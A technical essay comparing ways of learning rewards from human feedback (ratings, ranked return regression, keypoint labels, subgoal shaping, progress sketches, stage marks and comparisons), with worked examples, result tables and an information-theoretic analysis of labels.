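Published advice on $k$ differs by a factor of 30. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated robots and recommend a value near 1. Setting $k$ to 1 gave the best average in four of their six settings, but in one of those four it beat the runner-up by only 4 points, while the spread between runs was about 138. All their ratings were simulated, and they describe the work as still in progress.

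At $k = 1$, the probabilities describe a rater poorly. The clip with a return of 0.5 has a 36% chance of being rated "average", barely better than a random guess at 33%. The clip with the highest return has only a 43% chance of being rated "good". The loss can still train a reward model, because its gradient pushes returns in the right direction even when the probabilities are unrealistic. But the loss never comes close to zero, so the gradient keeps pushing returns after every clip is in its proper interval.

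Rose and colleagues also propose a new probability formula, with $-k$ times the squared distance from the return to the centre of the class as the exponent. If all the classes are equally wide, this formula is identical to the old one, because the exponents differ only by a quarter of $k$ times the squared width, which is then the same for every class and cancels. If the widths differ, as they normally do when the boundaries follow the rater's counts, the new formula can favour a class whose interval does not contain the return. Suppose "bad" runs from 0 to 0.8 and "good" from 0.8 to 1. A clip with a return of 0.7 is in the "bad" interval, but the formula favours "good" because 0.7 is closer to the centre of "good" (0.9) than to that of "bad" (0.4).

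Lopsided ratings cause a more practical problem. Nearly all of an untrained agent's clips are bad, and Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, found that this imbalance made reward learning unstable. Their ratings came from an AI model that processes images and text, but the problem does not depend on who rates the clips. Training uses small batches of clips, and many batches contained only one class. Those batches gave little information about where to place the boundaries between classes, so the reward model drifted towards predicting the most common class for every clip. Preferences are less affected, since one clip in a pair is usually better than the other even when both are bad.

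As a remedy, Luu and colleagues draw every batch so that it contains all the classes, and they weight the classes by frequency. They also replace the cross-entropy with the sum of absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which equals $2(1 - Q_\sigma(y))$ for a clip with rating $y$. This limits the effect of a mistaken rating. If the model gives the recorded class a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and keeps growing as the probability shrinks, while the new loss is 1.98 and cannot exceed 2. Christiano and colleagues handle mistaken preferences by assuming a fixed rate of random answers, but this did not help with ratings. Luu and colleagues suspect that the error rate is hard to estimate when there are several classes.

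### Ranking one clip from each class

Kharyal and colleagues drop the intervals altogether. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL or R4, relies only on the fact that a clip in a higher class should have a higher return than a clip in a lower one. At each training step, it draws one clip from every class, predicts their returns and ranks these from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest. Since the classes have the same numbers, the ranks should equal the ratings. The loss is the mean squared difference:

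$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\text{rank}(\sigma_i) - y(\sigma_i)\big)^2$$

In Kharyal and colleagues' example, three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model's returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. This ranking places the best clip correctly but swaps the other two, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 2/3.

Ordinary ranks don't work with gradient descent because they stay the same under small changes to the returns and then jump, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which approximate ordinary ranks but vary smoothly with the returns. A setting controls how smooth they are, and smoother ranks are less accurate.

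Dropping the intervals also makes the rating scale flexible. People can add a class when they see something worse than anything before, or merge two classes they no longer want to separate, and the loss still works because it depends only on the order of the classes. During training, Kharyal and colleagues start with fine distinctions among poor clips, when there is little else to rate, and later merge these into a single "low quality" class. They also say that having no boundaries leaves one fewer thing to tune. This is a little unfair to White and colleagues, whose boundaries are set automatically from the number of clips the rater puts in each class.

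### Can the true reward lose?

If a person's ratings reflect some true reward, that reward should minimise the loss. Kharyal and colleagues prove that it always does for R4, under certain assumptions, but may not for Rating-based RL. For Rating-based RL, they hold the class boundaries fixed and note that the loss pulls the returns in each class towards particular points, such as the centre of the interval. They then suppose that the true reward places every clip slightly above the centre of its class. Every clip is then in the right class, but moving the returns would still lower the loss.

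That construction does not quite fit White and colleagues' method, which recomputes the boundaries from the returns and always places the lowest clip at 0 and the highest at 1. But the conclusion still holds, as a small example shows. Suppose the true returns of four clips are 0, 4, 6 and 10, and a person rates the first two bad and the last two good. The normalised returns are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5. At $k = 30$, the two clips near the boundary each have a 95% chance of their correct rating, and the total loss is 0.10. A false reward that gives both bad clips 0 and both good clips 10 has a loss of almost zero. If the network can represent both rewards, training will favour the false one, which removes all differences in quality within each class.

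R4 has no such bias. Kharyal and colleagues' main theorem is that its set of solutions is complete (it contains every reward function that puts the classes in the right order) and minimal (it contains no others). If a reward function orders the classes correctly, any sample of one clip per class gets the ranks 0 to $n-1$ in the right order, and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every such sample, the ranks always equal the ratings, so the returns must rise from class to class. This holds for every pair of clips from different classes, because any two can appear together in a sample.

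The theorem assumes that the person rates by a fixed reward function without noise, that the network can represent this function, and that the soft ranks equal the true ranks. The last assumption matters least, because a second theorem allows each soft rank to be off by up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ must be below $(\sqrt{2n}-2)/(n-2)$, or about 0.45 for three classes and 0.39 for five. In that theorem, every reward with a loss of at most $\epsilon^2$ counts as a solution. Neither theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find a solution.

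The assumption that ratings are noise-free is much harder to accept. If the person mistakenly rates even one good clip as bad, the true reward no longer agrees with all the ratings. The minimal set contains only rewards that do, so it excludes the true reward.

Kharyal and colleagues respond with a separate analysis of noisy ratings. For a given clip, the expected loss is the squared distance between its rank and its average rating, plus the variance of the ratings, which the model cannot change. R4 therefore fits each clip's rank to its average rating, and it recovers the right order as long as truly better clips get higher ratings on average. This makes it tolerant of occasional mistakes, but not of a systematic bias that reverses the averages. The analysis leaves out the fact that a clip with a mistaken rating is also sampled as the representative of the wrong class. In practice, a clip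 usually has only one rating, so the network has to smooth out the errors across similar clips.

### What the losses cannot detect

The three losses differ most in what they ignore. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to analyse this by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since no amount of that data could distinguish them. Whether this ambiguity is harmful depends on what the reward is for. If every reward in a group leads to the same best policy, an agent can safely use any of them.

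We can apply the same test to losses, using three clips rated bad, average and good. Squared error treats these ratings as 1, 2 and 3. The table gives each loss for several sets of predicted returns. The Rating-based RL column sums the loss over the three clips with $k = 30$, and the R4 column uses exact ranks.

| Predicted returns (bad, average, good) | Squared error | Rating-based RL | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
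| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 101, 102, 103 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 378 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 30 | 243 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.67 | 11.3 | 0.67 |

Squared error changes if a constant is added to every predicted return or if every return is multiplied by a positive number other than one. The loss in rating-based RL doesn't, because normalisation removes both effects. The R4 loss is unaffected by any change that keeps the classes in order. All three losses stay the same if two clips with the same rating swap returns, so a rating loss can't determine which of two clips rated good is better. White and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their method may learn a less refined reward than preferences would.

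Rating-based RL discards the scale of the rewards and any constant added to them, which is mostly harmless. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, and adding a constant matters only if episodes differ in length. The Bradley-Terry loss is also unaffected by an added constant, but it depends on the scale of the returns. In this respect Rating-based RL retains less than a preference loss does, even though ratings are absolute.

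R4's extra freedom can matter more. Suppose one policy always behaves averagely and another alternates equally between good and bad stretches. If bad, average and good stretches have returns of 1, 2 and 3, both policies average 2 per stretch. If the returns are 1, 2 and 30, the alternating policy averages 15.5 and the other still averages 2. R4 has no basis for choosing between these rewards. In practice the choice is narrower, because the same network has to produce rewards for many different clips, but the remaining choice depends on the network and its training rather than on the rater's feedback.

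Ratings in ordered classes contain no information about the spacing between classes, and R4 at least avoids assuming any. The other two losses impose one. Squared error takes it from the numbers the researcher chose, and the Rating-based RL loss is lower when returns cluster within classes and lie far from the boundaries. Neither spacing has much to do with what the rater thinks. I still wouldn't call either choice foolish, since a policy needs some spacing and an arbitrary but regular one may be better than whatever the network produces.

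### How much of the absolute judgement survives?

The main argument for ratings is that a person can call two clips bad even when one is better. But none of these losses uses the words "bad" or "good". If the researcher renamed the classes "terrible", "bad" and "mediocre" and the rater sorted the clips the same way, the labels would still be 0, 1 and 2 and the fitted reward would not change.

If a person rates every clip bad, R4 learns nothing, because it has no other class to rank them against. Rating-based RL still stretches the returns from 0 to 1, so the least bad clip gets the top score, just as an excellent clip would. When the method normalises within each training batch, as both Luu and colleagues and Rose and colleagues describe it, a clip's position on the scale also changes with the other clips in the batch. Squared error gives every clip a low return, but only relative to a zero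 point that the researcher chose.

Absolute ratings still give the loss a common standard for ordering clips. If someone rates one clip "bad" on Monday and another "good" on Friday, the loss can place the second above the first, although nobody watched them together. The labels help the rater keep to the same standard over time. This is an advantage over isolated comparisons, but it only provides an order across many clips and doesn't measure how good each one is. White and colleagues' boundary between "bad" and "good" could in principle serve as a zero point for the reward, but their method uses it only inside the loss.

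*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White et al., 2025) brings back a fixed scale by adding a squared-error term to the Rating-based RL loss. It argues that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, and so ignores that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. That is true of a classifier with a separate output for each class, but Rating-based RL computes all the class probabilities from a single return. In the three-class example, a clip at 0.9 has a loss of 4.7 if it is rated "average" and 16 if it is rated "bad".

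The squared-error term makes a strong assumption about the spacing between rating classes. The target for a clip of n steps in class c is ln(1 + nc/2). For a 50-step clip, the targets for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 3.3 and 3.9, so moving from class 0 to class 1 raises the target about five times as much as moving from class 1 to class 2. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable when most early clips have low ratings, not to match how raters see quality.

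They let the model learn how to weight the two terms:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \log\lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{square}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \log\lambda_2$$

The best $\lambda^2$ for a given loss equals that loss. A term with a loss of 0.5 therefore gets four times the weight of a term with a loss of 2, so the model relies more on the term it already fits better. With simulated ratings on six control tasks, the combination generally did better than Rating-based RL alone.

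### Using the classes to train the policy

Ratings can also influence the policy without passing through a reward. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), by much of the team behind Rating-based RL, keeps that method's reward model but adds a term that pushes the policy away from behaviour with low ratings. The new method summarises the states and actions in each class by their averages and covariances, does the same for the current policy's behaviour, and measures the difference between the two with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The push has a weight of 1 for the lowest class and roughly halves with each class above it (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06), except that the top class exerts no push.

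Pushing the policy away from clips rated as failures uses the absolute label more directly than any of the reward losses do. A clip that lost a comparison may still be excellent, so pushing the policy away from it would be risky, whereas a clip rated "very bad" is much safer to avoid. The method is cruder at the top of the scale. With four classes, only "very good" counts as success, so the method treats clips rated "good" as failures too. A policy can also differ from bad behaviour in many ways without being any better, so the method depends on the learned reward to guide the policy towards better behaviour.

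The new term improved on plain Rating-based RL in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes. The largest gain, 226% for a four-legged robot with five classes, is doubtful because the robot's reported score, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to that of a two-legged walker with four classes, which looks like a copying error.

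## What do keypoint labels teach, if they carry no reward?

In reinforcement learning, a reward determines which behaviour is best and helps the agent find it. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) point out in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that human feedback can help the agent find the best behaviour without determining which behaviour that is. Keypoint labels are feedback of this kind. They don't evaluate the behaviour, so the agent still needs a reward from another source.

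### The keypoint predictor

Yuan and colleagues train the keypoint predictor $g$ with a loss that measures how far its prediction is from the nearest marked state, added up over the steps of each clip:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert g(s_t) - s_{t_{\text{key}}} \rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $s_{t_{\text{key}}}$ is the keypoint closest to $s_t$. After training, the predictor works on any state, including those in unlabelled recordings. Both the policy, $\pi(s_t, g(s_t))$, and the value network, which estimates the agent's expected return, receive the prediction as input.

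The ICLR version of the paper has a minus sign in front of this loss, so larger errors give a lower loss. If the marked state is cell 6 of a corridor, predicting cell 5 gives a loss of −1 and predicting cell 0 gives −6. Training minimizes the loss, so it would push the predictions away from the keypoints without limit. The minus sign is presumably another misprint, and implementers should leave it out.

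The predictor's only input in the formula is the current state, so its output adds no new facts about the agent's situation, and the policy could in principle learn to work out the same thing from the state alone. But the policy would have to learn it from a reward that may arrive very rarely, whereas the predictor learns from an error at every labelled step. People's knowledge of the important places reaches the policy through the predictor's parameters.

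### When the closest keypoint is behind the agent

Suppose an agent moves one cell per step along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. There is a key in cell 0, a locked door in cell 6 and the goal in cell 9. The agent starts in cell 3, picks up the key at step 3, opens the door at step 9 and reaches the goal at step 12. A person marks those three steps.

The table shows the predictor's target at several steps. "Closest" could mean closest in time or closest in state, but for these steps both meanings give the same answer.

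| Step | Agent's cell | Has the key? | Closest keypoint | Next keypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | Key (cell 0) | Key (cell 0) |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Key (cell 0), behind | Door (cell 6) |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | Key (cell 0), behind | Door (cell 6) |
| 7 | 4 | Yes | Door (cell 6) | Door (cell 6) |
| 10 | 7 | Yes | Door (cell 6), behind | Goal (cell 9) |
| 11 | 8 | Yes | Goal (cell 9) | Goal (cell 9) |

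Right after the agent picks up the key, the prediction points back to the cell where the key was. An agent that earned a reward for reaching the predicted state would turn around. Yuan and colleagues' agent earns no such reward, so its policy can learn to use the predicted location as a reference point without going there. That makes the wrong prediction less harmful, but the agent also gets no help finding the door at steps 4 and 5.

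Training on the next keypoint instead of the closest could fix this, but the state must then contain more information. Suppose the state contains the agent's cell but not whether it has the key. The agent passes through cell 1 twice, at step 2 on its way to the key and at step 4 on its way to the door, so the same state has two targets, cell 0 and cell 6. Because the loss is the unsquared distance to the target, every prediction from 0 to 6 gives the same total error. The predictor might settle on cell 3, where there is nothing to do. In a real maze, the point between two targets could be inside a wall. The closest-keypoint rule gives cell 0 on both visits, which is easier to learn but less useful. A predictor with a memory of earlier steps could distinguish the two visits.

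Past keypoints can also serve as a record of what the agent has done. *KeyMemVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that receives annotated key frames as memory. During training, this memory contains only frames from before the current step, and the policy separately predicts a description of the current subtask.

### The test in two mazes

Yuan and colleagues tested keypoints by comparing TD3BC with and without the predicted keypoint, in three training runs per maze. TD3BC is an algorithm that learns from recorded data by seeking a high estimated return while staying close to the recorded actions. Scores are on the usual scale, where 100 is the reference expert's score, and the ± figures show the spread between runs.

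| Maze | TD3BC | TD3BC with keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 131.7 ± 33.3 |
| Large | 97.1 ± 25.4 | 150.6 ± 60.2 |

The gains are large, but so are the spreads. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain is about 2.5 times its standard error in the medium maze and 1.4 times in the large one. With three runs on each side, neither gain is significant at the usual 5% level. Keypoints probably help here, since there is a gain in both mazes, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to rely on.

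Both agents also received a reward, which Yuan and colleagues describe as sparse. In the standard version of these mazes, the reward is 1 for each step the agent spends near the target and 0 otherwise. The experiment therefore tests keypoints as an addition to a correct reward. It does not test preferences or ratings, which are meant to replace the reward, and Yuan and colleagues leave the comparison of feedback types to future work.

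The experiment also has no arm in which a program chose the keypoints, so it doesn't show that a person was needed. Programs can choose intermediate goals quite easily. According to *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods for recorded data typically use the state a fixed number of steps ahead in the same recording. Such a subgoal takes no human time to choose and always comes later in the recording than the current state. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance improved as this distance grew from very small values, levelled off at around 20 to 25 steps, and could fall again when the subgoals were too far away for the policy to reach reliably.

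### Rewarding subgoals without changing the best policy

Marked moments can also enter the reward itself. The danger is that the agent may start to collect subgoals for their own sake, for example by picking up and dropping the key over and over. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. It assigns a number $\Phi$, the potential, to each situation and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

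$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If we add up these extra rewards over an episode, discounting each one, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. The first is the same whatever the agent does, and if the potential counts as zero once the episode ends, every route gets the same total from shaping. The best policy therefore stays the same, but the agent gets signals along the way.

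Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, define the potential as a constant $\eta$ times the number of subgoals the agent has achieved so far, in order. The count depends on the history of the episode, so a subgoal still counts after the agent has moved on, but they show that the best policy stays the same.

In the corridor, with $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent earns 0.99 for picking up the key and 0.98 for opening the door, and loses 0.01 on every step between the two. A naive potential that is $\eta$ in a subgoal state and zero everywhere else would give the agent 0.99 for arriving at the key and penalize it by 1 for moving on. This shaping is also potential-based, so it doesn't change the best policy either.

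Okudo and Yamada asked ten people to choose two subgoals each in two navigation tasks: a grid of four rooms, and a pinball game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. For a robot arm that picks up an object and moves it, they asked five others to describe the behaviour in writing, as if teaching a child. All five gave the same two subgoals, reaching the object and then grasping it. The table shows how long the agents took on average to reach a given level of performance.

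| Task and target | Human subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: goal within 50 steps (episodes) | 36 | 38 | 54 | 376 |
| Pinball: goal within 1,000 steps (episodes) | 64 | 72 | 101 | 92 |
| Robot arm: 60% success (epochs) | 75 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

In the navigation tasks, random subgoals did nearly as well as human ones. Okudo and Yamada attribute this to how often a random state is on an optimal route. This happened about 65% of the time in the four rooms, about 20% in pinball and never for the robot arm. With the arm, human subgoals were significantly better than random ones, though not significantly better than no shaping. Yuan and colleagues also tested keypoints in mazes, so random states might have worked almost as well there as the ones people marked.

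The four-room results also show that learning speed depends heavily on how a method uses the labels. The naive potential used the same human subgoals as the successful method but took ten times as many episodes. Tuning $\eta$ matters too, because the guarantee covers only the best policy, not the speed of learning. The best $\eta$ in both navigation tasks was a hundredth of the reward at the goal, and setting it to 1 in the four-room task made learning worse.

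A program can estimate how far a state has progressed through the subgoals instead of counting them. In *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021), a companion method groups the states between human subgoals and uses these groups to shape the reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subtasks, describes a classifier that assigns each state to one of several ordered subgoal regions. Training alternates between fitting the classifier and correcting its labels so that each recording passes through the regions in order. The potential is the number of the most likely region.

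### Drawing a curve of progress

The methods above treat all subgoals as equal steps, although opening a door may be a much bigger step than picking up a key. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) also asks people for the size of each step. The annotator moves through a video and draws a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how close the robot is to completing its task. One person can label hundreds of frames per minute this way.

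Annotators largely agreed about which of two frames in an episode was better, but their sketches often differed in scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore train the reward model mainly on the order of frames. If one frame is more than 0.2 higher than another on the sketch, its predicted reward should be at least 0.1 higher. Suppose a person drew 0.3 and 0.6 for two frames and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.45. The second prediction should be at least 0.60, so the loss is 0.15. A second term pushes rewards above 0.9 for frames the person marked as successful and below 0.7 for the rest. Training thus uses a sketch as many comparisons between frames of one episode, plus an absolute threshold for success.

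Sketches of 894 block-lifting episodes and 1,201 block-stacking episodes were enough to assign rewards to a much larger store of recordings. In ten trials with ordinary blocks, the resulting policies lifted the block 80% of the time and stacked it 60%. Early policies exploited mistakes in the reward model, so people sketched the episodes where this happened and the researchers retrained, usually two or three times per task.

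Cabi and colleagues say that sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments. They expect it to be hard when speed matters or when movements repeat, as in walking. A walking robot has no natural "60% complete", and keypoints share this limitation. Preferences suit walking better because a person can judge the gait as a whole.

### Marking stages

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar progress curve from a few marked moments. Annotators mark the first and last frame of each subtask in a robot video. A program then calculates the average share of time each subtask takes across all videos, assigns the subtask that share of the total progress, and increases progress evenly between the marks.

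Suppose a second agent in the corridor takes 11 steps to get the key, 6 to reach the door and 3 to reach the goal, for a total of 20. The first agent took 3, 6 and 3. The three stages take up 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 of the first clip and 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 of the second, so their average shares are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Both agents therefore have progress of 0.40 when they get the key and 0.80 when they open the door. If progress were elapsed time, getting the key would count as 0.25 in the first clip and 0.55 in the second. Chen and colleagues report that with such time-based labels, a fully flattened T-shirt could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

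They used the curve to improve behaviour cloning, in which a policy copies recorded actions. The policy copies a short stretch of a demonstration with more weight the more progress the model predicts for it, and ignores stretches with negative progress. They tested the policies on folding T-shirts, with 12 trials per condition:

| Training method | Success from a flat shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
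|---|---|---|
| Copy all demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Copy only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weight by a model trained on elapsed time (ReWiND) | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weight by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The comparison with ReWiND is the most informative because both methods weight the same demonstrations. There were only twelve trials, and the two models differ in more than their labels, but the advantage is sizable for both starting positions.

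Stage marks have to be redone for every new task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 21 actions that recur across tasks, such as pouring or pulling. One network recognises the current action and passes it to a second network, which predicts the remaining share of the episode. The second network's training target is again based on elapsed time, so the recognised action is an extra input, much like the keypoint for Yuan and colleagues, except that the reward model receives it instead of the policy. On ten tasks, this input reduced the mean squared error from 0.034 to 0.026, and also using it to choose between specialised parts of the network reduced the error to 0.020. Reinforcement learning with the resulting rewards raised a robot's success rate from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard.

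Boundaries between stages don't show what went wrong within a stage. Annotators in *Grana* (2026) mark stretches of "suboptimal" or "regressed" execution as well as the boundaries. Unlike bare keypoints, these marks evaluate behaviour, rather like labels on the individual steps of a language model's written reasoning. In one example, a robot assembling a model aeroplane is on the seventh of nine subtasks when a screw slips. The slip resets progress on that subtask to zero but leaves the six completed ones intact.

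*Event2Reward* (2026) turns similar marks back into comparisons. Annotators mark where progress stalls, reverses and recovers, and each mark indicates which moments in the recording are further along than others. The model learns the numbers from these comparisons. For about 88% of 8,146 recordings, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same main category as people who had not seen its labels, so a machine may be able to do much of this marking. Robometer, a reward model that *ProcVLM* (2026) uses as a baseline, trains on both progress values for single frames and comparisons between whole recordings.

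The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes how quickly work on progress rewards has grown. Progress rewards and keypoints share a motivation, which is that a signal recording only final success reveals little about what happened along the way.

### Keypoints in time and in space

In much of robotics, a keypoint is a location rather than a marked time step. The six keypoints in *HuScale* (2026), for instance, are a humanoid robot's pelvis, head, hands and feet. A policy predicts where each should go, and a controller moves the body accordingly.

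Tang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use both ideas in *ReLAM* and call the moments "keyframes". Their software picks out points on the objects in a video and tracks them from frame to frame. A keyframe is a frame where these points change direction most sharply, so the software automatically finds the kind of "turns" that Yuan and colleagues' annotators marked in the mazes. A network learns to predict where the points will be at each successive keyframe. The agent earns a reward for moving the points closer to their next predicted position, and a bonus when they arrive. The agent works through the positions in order and never has to return to one it has passed, so rewarding it for reaching them is safe here.

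A program can also use the meaning of moments to judge which ones matter. *KOI* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses an AI model to find the frames of a demonstration where a subgoal is complete and, between these, adds the frame with the most movement. The agent's reward depends on how closely it matches the demonstration, with extra weight on these frames. In most of the tasks where Lu and colleagues compared them, either kind of frame worked better than taking every tenth frame. This suggests that the choice of moments matters, but it doesn't show that a person has to make it.

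### Comparisons that only guide exploration

Whether feedback acts as reward or as guidance depends on how the learner uses it as well as on the label format. Torne and colleagues collect binary comparisons, which are usually used to train a reward model, and use them only to decide where the agent should explore. Their annotators see two states the agent has visited and choose the one closer to the goal.

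A network learns an estimated distance to the goal, $f$, from these choices using the Bradley-Terry model. The agent then returns to a visited state, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha f}$, and explores at random from there. With $\alpha = 1$ and three states at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the probabilities more equal, which is sensible if the comparisons are unreliable.

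The policy trains on the recorded attempts rather than on $f$, using hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever state the agent reached as the goal. An attempt to reach the door that ends at the key is still a correct example of how to reach the key. If an annotator's mistakes swap the first two distances in the example, the agent starts from the worse state 71% of the time and the better one 26% of the time, but the examples it collects are as valid as before. Mistaken comparisons therefore slow exploration without changing what the agent is trying to achieve, as they would in a learned reward.

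In six simulated tasks with simulated comparisons, this method did better than learning a reward from preferences. Torne and colleagues also recruited 109 people from 13 countries, who gave 2,678 labels for a simulated kitchen task. On average, a person took less than two minutes to give 30 labels. The agent learned faster from these labels than from simulated ones, perhaps because the simulated labels came from a simple distance formula, while people take more into account. On a real robot that started from five demonstrations, about 130 labels over 20 hours of training were enough for it to learn to pick up and place an object.

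The drawback of this robustness is that the task has to be one of reaching a particular state. If two routes both reach the goal and one is clumsy, the comparisons can't make the agent prefer the other. A person can express that preference by choosing between clips of the two routes.

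## How much information can one label carry?

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit of information. Suppose a researcher has 1,024 candidate reward functions, one of which matches what a person wants. A well-chosen comparison between two clips can rule out half of them, so ten comparisons could be enough to find the right one. A label with four equally likely answers could rule out three quarters of the candidates each time, so five such labels could be enough.

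A label with $m$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits. A rating with $n$ classes therefore carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and a ranking of $K$ clips carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, because $K$ clips can be ordered in $K!$ ways.

| Label | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference without ties | 2 | 1 |
| Preference with "equal" | 3 | 1.58 |
| Rating in three classes | 3 | 1.58 |
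| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Choice of the best of 16 clips | 16 | 4 |
| Ranking of four clips | 24 | 4.58 |
| Three keypoints in a 200-step clip | 1,313,400 | 20.3 |

A preference with ties has the same information ceiling as a three-class rating, because both allow three answers. Graded comparisons raise the ceiling a little. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". If annotators can apply either grade to either option, there are four possible answers and the ceiling is 2 bits.

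Keypoint labels can in theory carry by far the most information, but much of that capacity is false precision. If people place their marks only to the nearest ten steps, there are 1,140 possible markings, and the maximum falls to 10.2 bits. More importantly, the marks show where to look but not how good the behaviour was, so the learner can't use them to narrow down the candidate reward functions unless it also knows how the person judged the clip.

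Even a large set of labels contains little information by computing standards. The 2,000 comparisons that Yuan and colleagues collected for a typical task hold at most 3,170 bits, or about 400 bytes. They used these labels to train networks with tens of thousands of parameters, and in the ant mazes the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the hand-written reward. Most of what such a network predicts about unlabelled behaviour must therefore come from how it generalises between similar states.

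### Predictable answers and wrong answers

A label carries the most information it can only if every answer is equally likely. Otherwise the learner could have partly predicted the answer. The average information in an answer is its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. If 90% of an untrained agent's clips are bad, 8% average and 2% good, a three-class rating carries 0.54 bits on average, about a third of its maximum. A comparison between two of the bad clips could still carry a full bit.

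*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an extreme example in which absolute quality labels add no information to the samples because every label is positive. Error-free preferences between pairs of the same samples still narrow down the unknown parameter, and the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

Mistakes reduce the information further. If either clip is equally likely to be the better one, and the person picks the better one with probability $q$, the label carries

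$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time carries only 0.19. The loss is steep because the learner doesn't know which labels are wrong. Finding the right reward among 1,024 candidates takes at least 19 labels at 90% accuracy and at least 53 at 75%. At 60% accuracy, a label carries 0.03 bits, so it takes about 34 of them to match one reliable answer.

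More classes can make up for more mistakes. For example, a rating with three equally likely classes that is right 75% of the time carries 0.52 bits if its errors are split evenly between the other two classes. That is nearly as much as a preference that is right 90% of the time. If the errors only fall in a neighbouring class, which is more realistic, the rating carries 0.67 bits. Whether ratings carry more information than preferences in practice depends on how often people make mistakes in each format.

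### Answers that look informative

An annotator who always presses the left key, on pairs in random order, produces labels that look like coin flips. They have the maximum entropy of 1 bit each and carry no information about the reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of human comparisons around this problem. The log-odds of choosing one option are

$$\eta + \beta\Delta$$

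where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention this comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a bias towards one option, for example because of its position or format. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where $\beta$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.

Under Xing's model, an even split between two options can mean that they are about equally good. It can also mean that one is much better but hardly anyone noticed, as when a fluent answer from a language model contains a subtle error. These cases can't be told apart from the choices alone, because $\beta$ and $\Delta$ appear in the model only as a product. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the two options similar rewards in both cases.

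Collecting more labels can compensate for inattention, but it takes many more. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to decide which of two options is better, when the labeler's attention $\beta$ and the size of the difference $\Delta$ are known. Keeping the chance of error at 5% or less takes at least 4 labels when $\beta\Delta$ is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1. If the difference stays the same and attention falls to a tenth, the minimum is therefore about 80 times as high.

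Uneven attention can also make a Bradley-Terry fit rank the options in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but the fit ranks B first because B's frequent wins over C raise its score above A's.

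Xing measured how much information people's choices contain that a single score per model cannot express. The data were 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. The best-fitting scores for 32 models lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, or an estimated 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. This loss is statistically significant but tiny. It may not come from voters' inattention, because pooling votes from different people and questions can produce the same pattern.

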